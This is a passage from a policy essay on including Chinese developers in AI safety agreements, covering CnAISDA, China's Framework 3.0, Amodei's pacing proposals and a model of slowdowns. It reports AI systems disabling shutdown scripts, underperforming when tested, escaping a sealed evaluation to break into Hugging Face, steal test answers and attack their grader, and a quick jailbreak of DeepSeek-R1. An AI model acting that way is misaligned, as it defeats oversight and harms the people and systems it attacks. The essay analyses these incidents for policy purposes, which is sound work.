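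Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, which could explain why they do less safety work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists safety evaluation among the activities that the shortage limits, along with training models and serving users. When a company is as short of chips as Moonshot was in July, every safety test uses computing time it could have sold.

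But many tests are cheap. Ten full-length attempts on UK AISI's practice network would cost $460 at the institute's estimated price for GLM-5.2. If K3 were ten times as expensive to run, the bill would still be under $5,000, and Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. Irregular hosted and tested K3 itself. Moonshot also found enough computing power to compare K3.1 Pro with a version trained on unfiltered data, which probably cost much more than running a standard test on a finished model.

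The shortage of computing power doesn't explain the differences between companies either. Tencent and DeepSeek are subject to the same American export controls as other Chinese developers, yet both have recently done more on safety. xAI has built some of the world's largest AI data centres but still failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment. Publishing results that a company already has requires almost no computing power.

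A shortage of chips is a more convincing explanation for doing less of the expensive safety work. Researchers may need to train many versions of a model to learn which method makes it safer, and a company may want a second model to monitor every conversation for misuse. Chinese companies with few spare chips will do less of both. A partner in safety coordination could reasonably accept that, but not a missing report on tests that cost a few thousand dollars.

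### A safety institute that does not test

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its founders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It also advises the government. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

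CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. Its leaders say it has the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes well-connected people to talk to, but not a Chinese agency that can examine Kimi and vouch for the result.

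Some of the members do test models. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it more regularly than other Chinese testers have theirs. But its published results are of limited use for deciding whether to trust a particular company. CAICT tested 15 Chinese models and made most of the results anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

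The choice of tests has also varied. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, the benchmark once covered power-seeking, the tendency of a model to acquire more control than its task needs, but the 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the invention of false facts. That November, CAICT reported that most coding models lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in the same report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* later reported that a state-backed tester was extending its benchmark to frontier risks.

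### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives loss of control a much more prominent place. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance. The government released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

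In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond human control. The framework lists ways a model may depart from its instructions, such as taking permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and hiding its abilities. TC260 cites cases of models altering or disabling a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of test environments into real systems to raise their scores. The last example closely matches the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company.

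TC260 also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them. It does not, in that passage, ask developers to withhold weights.

Other parts of the framework serve different aims. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", though it also makes risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance. It lists American-style export controls as a safety risk, saying that "individual countries" are maliciously cutting off the supply of chips and software. If American negotiators agreed to discuss every risk in the framework, they would end up discussing whether to lift the chip restrictions.

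The framework is guidance, and a company can ignore it without penalty. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the 2025 edition wasn't binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. If standards or regulations do follow from the third edition, the most important change would be turning its list of dangerous behaviours into tests that a model must pass before release.

### Does Beijing mean it?

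The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, including the political security of the Communist Party. China Media Project argues that when Chinese companies promise *anquan*, foreigners too readily assume they mean preventing catastrophes. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge also contributed to the standard that puts violations of socialist values at the top of its list of risks. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the group Human Rights in China, cites research finding that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

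China Media Project also tested the models with a harmless question, asking in English about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek and Zhipu models named none and praised the government's work. In late 2025 China Media Project reported that DeepSeek-R1, despite being heavily regulated, had given accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. Getting them took the researchers about five minutes, using an old trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

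Carnegie's researchers put more weight on how Beijing's priorities are changing. Matt Sheehan argues that official uses of *anquan* have begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe and may be influencing the leadership. But they attribute the government's support for the association mainly to a desire for a role in world affairs, and in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* they ask whether the association is "mostly talk". Carnegie and China Media Project therefore disagree less about Beijing's current priorities than about how far those priorities are likely to change.

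On one important point, events in 2026 have supported Carnegie over China Media Project, which had argued that Beijing was too committed to open source to reverse course. Since then, officials have discussed limiting foreigners' access to Chinese model weights, Zhipu has released a model in stages, and DeepSeek has written a policy that allows it to withhold its best model. These moves are weaker evidence of concern about safety than they look, because a company may keep a model closed to earn more from it, and a government may do so to deny it to rivals.

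Beijing's desire for political control could also make its concern about some dangers sincere. Thorbecke points out that a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten that control. This gives Beijing a reason to cooperate on preventing loss of control over AI and cyberattacks that could hit Chinese networks. That motive gives it less reason to act when criminals use a Kimi model mainly against clinics and councils abroad.

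The planned AI legislation should provide better evidence. If it makes tests for hacking and biological dangers a condition of release, and lets a regulator hold back a model that fails, Carnegie's reading will look much stronger. A law that mostly extends the existing content checks would support China Media Project's reading, as would continued anonymity for companies that do badly in CAICT's tests. The most persuasive evidence for Carnegie's reading would be the CAC delaying a popular, profitable model because it was too good at hacking.

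Outsiders can gather some evidence without waiting for Beijing. They could repeat China Media Project's questions with current models, including K3.1 Pro, in Chinese and English, and compare how firmly each model refuses political requests and requests for help with weapons. Concordia AI's monitoring suggests the results would be better than in 2025, at least for misuse. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's overall risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

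## Why do supporters say safety agreements need Chinese developers?

Supporters of including Chinese developers argue mostly from self-interest, so their case doesn't depend on Beijing caring about safety for the right reasons. They say that AI built in one country can hurt people in another, that nobody can take back a model's weights after publication, and that developers who slow down alone lose their lead. These arguments support different kinds of agreement. A hotline and shared tests may be enough for someone who worries about accidents that cross borders, but someone who wants the whole field to slow down needs Chinese developers to join an agreement on the pace of development.

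### Harm crosses borders

An AI agent that attacks computer networks can reach any machine on the internet, in any country. Companies in both the United States and China now build models that can carry out such attacks, as tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3 showed. But a government can give orders only to developers under its own jurisdiction, so rules that bind only one country's developers leave its people and businesses exposed to models built in the other.

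Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, makes this argument from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is also concerned that a country harmed by an accident could mistake it for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and shut down part of China's power grid, officials in Beijing would have little time or information to tell whether it was a technical failure or an attack, and they might retaliate before they knew.

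Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a guess, but a botnet of that size would include Chinese computers as well as American ones.

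The incidents so far are weaker evidence for this argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies were American. UK AISI's incident the same month fits the argument better, because an American model misbehaved in a British government test.

Countries can defend their own networks, ban models they distrust and test foreign models without anyone's permission, as UK AISI and CAISI did with K3. A sceptic could therefore accept that harm crosses borders and still see no need for an agreement. But outside testing helps defenders prepare for what K3 can do without changing the model itself. A ban would not keep a criminal in another country from downloading Kimi, though it would stop law-abiding American firms from using it. Chatham House expects a ban to mainly hurt the American start-ups that rely on Chinese models, and notes that sanctions over intellectual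 property do not limit what models already in circulation can do.

An agreement to address this worry could be modest. Xiao suggests that the two governments name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither will accept. They could also work towards common expectations for pre-release testing and incident reporting, starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Most of this work would fall to governments, but Moonshot is relevant because of what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks but the state has the power to act in a crisis.

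### Nobody can take back published weights

Yoshua Bengio spoke by video link at China's main AI conference in July 2026. He warned that decisions to share open-weight models are irreversible and that their safeguards are easier to remove, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. He proposed developing a good evaluation, sharing the models that are "not too dangerous" and withholding those above a threshold of risk.

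Releasing a model's files cannot be undone, which is a reason for caution with any developer. It is also a reason to include Chinese developers, because they publish so many of these models. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese models account for 41% of downloads, more than the American share. CTV News reports that they account for about 60% of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Anyone else who wants to influence a release has to persuade the developer or its government before the files go online.

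If UK AISI and CAISI had found something alarming in K3, they would have had only four days before Moonshot's deadline to persuade the company to act, and Moonshot had not agreed to listen to them.

The main objection is that open weights also help defenders, and the Hugging Face incident is a good example. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models in a sealed environment. Chatham House reports that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then moved across OpenAI's internal network to a computer that was online. From there they broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole the answers to the test they were taking. Amodei adds that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

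Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai in Beijing, to contain the attack. CTV News reports that it did so because the guardrails on American closed models were too strong. Defenders often have to analyse attack code and retrace an intruder's steps, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can run it privately, so no provider can refuse a request or close the account during an emergency.

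This is a serious objection to banning capable open-weight models, but Bengio proposed withholding only those above a threshold. GLM-5.2 was far from the top, scoring well under half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A threshold near the level of the strongest closed models would have left it available to Hugging Face. American developers could also make defenders less dependent on open weights by giving vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions.

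Xiao thinks the incident shows why international cooperation is important. That reading is generous, because Z.ai's known contribution was publishing a useful model beforehand. This required no agreement between the countries, and a badly designed one could have prevented it.

Controls on publication, such as a rule about releasing weights, would not have prevented the incident, because the agents escaped in a private research environment. Chatham House notes that this happened before American officials would have had a chance to review the models. To prevent a repeat, an agreement would also have to cover how developers test models internally, which China's rules on public services do not cover either.

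It is unclear whether Chinese developers would accept a threshold. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, told Reuters that China might plausibly reconsider open releases of frontier models but that "the bar for doing so is high". Ideally, in Loke's view, China and the United States would agree on common standards for pre-release testing and red lines for the most advanced open models. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes a more hostile post by Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, who wrote that everyone should have open and inexpensive access to frontier intelligence and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to provide it. DeepSeek has since adopted a more flexible policy that allows it to withhold its most dangerous models.

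Some Americans are also suspicious of the big American laboratories. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Any threshold proposed by companies that sell closed models will invite that charge. A threshold based on published tests that apply equally to every open-weight model, including American ones, would be easier to defend.

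### Developers who slow down alone lose ground

In his essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could cause a catastrophe.

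Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask companies to stop training. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because models were so weak that studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that researchers could use the time well, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

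Supporters argue that a developer that slows down alone risks being overtaken by its rivals, and that Chinese developers are close enough behind to do so. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's conclusion that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if democracies slowed any further, the Chinese projects could pull ahead and allow China to dominate them militarily. A longer slowdown would therefore require China to slow down too.

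OpenAI has said that slowing down alone hurt its competitive position. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals in that case were mainly American, so OpenAI would have faced pressure to keep up even without Chinese competition. An agreement among American companies could reduce some of that pressure, but not the fear of losing to Chinese companies.

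### What the American proposals ask of China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

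China therefore comes in at the last step, and the request goes to Beijing rather than Moonshot. Amodei wants the United States and China to agree on a speed limit for AI. He told CBS they should at least agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. At the same time, he asked Washington to restrict Chinese developers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists his requests: sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

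*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk soon came out in favour. Altman asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. He told *Fortune* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. Altman's approach centres on an agreement between governments, whereas Amodei treats such an agreement as the last of three steps, which may prove much harder than the others.

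On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, can surpass people. Constantin explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make". That wording would include Moonshot as well as Google, if Moonshot counts as a frontier developer.

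OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between five equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, the average error that developers try to reduce in the first stage of training. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

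Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. A Chinese company that joined this effort would have to publish its curve too, which is a much smaller request than a limit on training. But Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code through graded practice.

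The omission matters because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable even when its pretraining is no better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

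Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was K3 with much more post-training, so both models would have counted the same under a limit based on the base model's perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that result held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed every developer to concentrate on post-training.

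Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would score badly on ordinary text because it would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its developer could claim to be well within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures, though weaker than other pacing proposals.

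Amodei (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It restates the plan's global step, in which the United States would coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States would thus ask China to cooperate while still restricting its supply of chips.

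### How long could the leaders slow down alone?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that the leading developers are *g* months ahead, meaning that the followers need *g* months at full speed to reach the leaders' present position. The leaders slow to a fraction *s* of full speed and the followers do not slow at all. Each month the followers close the gap by 1 − *s* months' worth of progress, so they catch up in

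*g* / (1 − *s*) months.

With a lead of 8 months and leaders at half speed, that gives 8 / 0.5 = 16 months.

This assumes that the followers don't depend on the leaders. In practice they may learn from the leaders' published methods, distil their models or steal their secrets, and then a slowdown among the leaders slows the followers as well. Let *i* be the share of the followers' speed advantage that survives. The time becomes

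*g* / ((1 − *s*) × *i*) months.

If *i* is 0.5, the followers move at three quarters of full speed and need 32 months to catch up.

| Share of the speed advantage that survives (*i*) | Followers' speed | Months until they catch up | Delay the leaders can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 16 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 75% of full | 32 | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 62.5% of full | 64 | 32 months |
| 0 | 50% of full | Never | No limit |

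The delay in the last column is how far behind their original schedule the leaders are when the followers catch up. For instance, leaders who work at half speed for 16 months do 8 months' work and end up 8 months late. The delay is always *g* / *i*, however sharply the leaders slow down. If *i* is 1, the delay equals the lead, which is the case where Amodei's rule about slowing only by the size of the lead is exactly right.

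The value of *i* therefore affects whether American developers need China's agreement. Amodei wants an extra year or two. With an 8-month lead, the Americans could gain only 8 months on their own if followers are fully independent. If followers lose half their speed advantage, the Americans could gain 16 months on their own, which is within the range Amodei wants.

The case for including Chinese developers depends partly on the dispute over Kimi's origins. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, as some say, then *i* is low, which makes an American slowdown safer and an agreement with China less urgent. If Chinese models are largely home-grown, as others say, then *i* is close to 1. In that case, the United States cannot slow down for long without China, and Moonshot and its competitors have a much stronger claim to be included.

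*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is the main objection to the claim that pacing AI development must include China from the start. The group suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic rules and expand them into international ones.

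Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a different reason why the United States can risk slowing down. Parrack says that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. More computing power means more AI researchers and experiments running at once, and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. In Parrack's illustration, followers with far fewer chips might never reach the leaders' full speed. Parrack also notes that this could go wrong if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, if export controls failed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

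The size of the lead also depends on what is measured. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI when one country may have the better mathematical model and the other more AI in its factories. K3.1 Pro came close to the best American models on a coding test, but K3 was about five months behind Anthropic on UK AISI's practice network. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. If *g* is that lag, the longest delay the leaders could accept would be four to seven months if *i* were 1, or eight to 14 months if *i* were 0.5.

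Supporters of an agreement can reply that in all these calculations the leaders gain only a limited amount of time, which may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. For the leaders in the illustration to gain five years, *i* would have to be about 0.13. Few people on either side of the argument about Kimi believe that Chinese developers depend on American ones that much, or at least they have offered no measurement to support it.

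Lifland would still begin without China. He wants American developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This addresses the worry that China will never believe an American offer to slow down, but it uses up some of the American lead during the talks.

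Other supporters want preparations to begin before anyone commits to a slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to draft guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare verification methods. The campaign group Pause AI goes furthest, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the group is also asking for a treaty that China would sign.

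### How Beijing and Washington answered

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. News reports presented his answer as a rejection of a slowdown, but in the quoted remarks he objected to treating China as a threat and did not say whether Beijing would accept a limit that applied to both countries.

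Chinese commentators were less ambiguous. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford tests and audits, while smaller competitors would struggle to. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to do so.

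They also pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. Its plans for a stock market listing, reportedly at a valuation of around $2 trillion, became public the day before Amodei's essay. Fudan University (2026) had noted similar timing in June, when Anthropic called on major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research days after reportedly filing for a listing. Global Times also cited the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

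That last criticism has since weakened. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but they are short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants.

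The suspicion that a slowdown would protect America's lead has better support, because Anthropic says it wants to preserve that lead. It credits export controls with protecting the lead and says a shortage of computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories. Americans such as Karpf also object to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop AI. But a slowdown could still be necessary even if Anthropic would profit from it.

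Whether a slowdown would keep Chinese developers behind depends on what it limits. If every developer had to improve at the same reduced rate, the Americans would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted. If the rule set a common ceiling on capability, the followers could keep improving until they reached it, and the gap would shrink. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, so it could be better for Moonshot than Chinese critics of a slowdown assume. Chip controls would still favour the Americans once the ceiling rose. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one.

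Some Chinese experts have moved from questioning American motives to saying what they would restrict. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report on a Hong Kong forum in early December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or independently rewrite their goals.

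Gao's exception partly overlaps with Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement. An agreement limited to AI systems that change themselves without human approval might therefore attract people in both countries who would reject a general slowdown. Such an agreement would still be hard to write. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

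Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Such an agreement would help address harm that crosses borders, and it would not require anyone to slow down.

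Like Beijing, Trump rejected a slowdown. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. In a telephone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played to an audience, Trump said, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." The House speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Each government could therefore point to the other as a reason not to slow down. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, a far smaller commitment than a speed limit.

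Moonshot's own position on pacing is unclear. The officials and academics who answered Amodei do not speak for the company, nor does DeepSeek's engineer. Moonshot's October promise about hacking ability covers which weights it will publish, not how fast it will train new models. Whether a slowdown would serve its commercial interests also depends on the terms. If only the leading American developers slowed down, Moonshot would have time to catch up, and a common ceiling above Kimi's present level would restrict it little at first. A limit on every developer's rate of progress would keep it in its current position relative to competitors just as it prepares to go public.

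## Why do opponents want Chinese developers kept out or at a distance?

Most opponents of inclusion accept that Chinese AI could harm people abroad. They doubt that working with Moonshot or the Chinese government would reduce that harm, and some expect it to strengthen China. Their four main arguments count against different forms of inclusion, and several people who make them still support talks with China.

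### Safety research can improve a rival's models

A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, warns that joint work could help Chinese developers do both. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Researchers use those marks to train a second model to predict what people will like, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

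A model trained on raters' preferences learns to give the kinds of answers they prefer, such as clear and accurate explanations, or a refusal when someone asks for a bomb recipe. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. RAND points out that the same method can also teach a model Communist Party ideology.

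Every serious developer now knows this method, so explaining it to Moonshot would change nothing. Tests of hacking ability are a more current example. Each test has tasks and a program that scores each attempt, which a developer also needs for reinforcement learning. A developer could have its model attack each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws hundreds of times, count the milestones each attempt reached, and adjust the model to make better attempts more likely. Partial credit would help a model that never finishes an exploit, as was the case with K3 in July, because the model could still learn from getting closer.

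Research on verification carries much less of this risk. Suppose testers examine a Kimi model before release and compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. Once Moonshot publishes the files, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the released model is the one the testers examined. Improving this method would not help Moonshot train a stronger Kimi. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists verification mechanisms and shared protocols as areas that may suit cooperation.

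RAND advised the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and talk about risk management and incident reporting instead. The two sides could compare their risk frameworks, discuss where to set red lines and exchange lessons about running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND wanted contact to start early because experts who already know each other can cooperate more easily later, as they did when Washington shared nuclear locks with Moscow.

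RAND also worries that help with safety, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, could lead Chinese organisations to adopt AI faster and in more dangerous places, because a more controllable model is easier to put into a weapon or a power grid. This worry is only convincing if doubts about safety are holding Chinese users back now, and there is little sign of that. Moonshot launched K3 without waiting for outside testers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

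The usual reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress at the top laboratories speeds up. Amodei believes it has sped up drastically since the summer, which would strengthen RAND's argument.

A better reply is that Americans would also benefit from a safer Kimi, for example if Moonshot learned to filter its training data more thoroughly. Whether that benefit justifies sharing the knowledge with Moonshot depends on the method, so a ban on all technical exchange seems too broad. RAND's caution makes more sense as a default, with exceptions for work like verification.

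This argument is mainly a reason not to exchange safety methods. It is also a reason not to give Moonshot the tasks from a hacking test, but a government institute can still test the model and tell the company only the results. Consultation, public commitments and binding limits can also go ahead without transferring any technical knowledge.

### Nobody can hold Moonshot to a promise

In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, base their argument on China's record. In 2006 Beijing signed a technology agreement that put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of its nuclear power programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.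 Beijing also says it respects the UN sanctions on North Korea that it voted for, but in 2022 the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea.

De La Bruyère and Picarsic expect the same with AI. They predict that Beijing will offer cooperation on safety in return for easier access to American technology and data. It would then help write agreements that hold American companies back, break those agreements, and demand more concessions in return for complying in future.

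The Westinghouse case is mostly a warning about sharing technology, since the Chinese side stole designs during a commercial deal. The sanctions case is more like a safety agreement. Other governments knew what China had promised and believed they saw it breaking that promise, but they couldn't make it stop. Better monitoring of AI developers would not solve that problem unless violations also had consequences.

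The forecast about concessions is harder to judge. In May 2026, while the two governments were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that he knew nothing of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. Nothing in that account shows that the United States traded chips for safety talks, but the overlap helps explain why Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest.

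Since Beijing can overrule Moonshot, a foreign partner might look to Chinese regulators to enforce the company's promises. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, warns that these regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. The same essay gives a more hopeful example, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside two Chinese bodies. Both bodies sit within ministries led by the Party, yet the arrangement has produced real technical checks. But China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which sites to open. The inspections show that foreign inspectors can work in China, but not that they could find a site Beijing wanted to hide.

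Tsinghua University scholar Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. For AI, Dong proposes tests that third parties can repeat and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

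Dong admits that AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A single certificate would therefore be worth little, and inspectors would have to keep checking.

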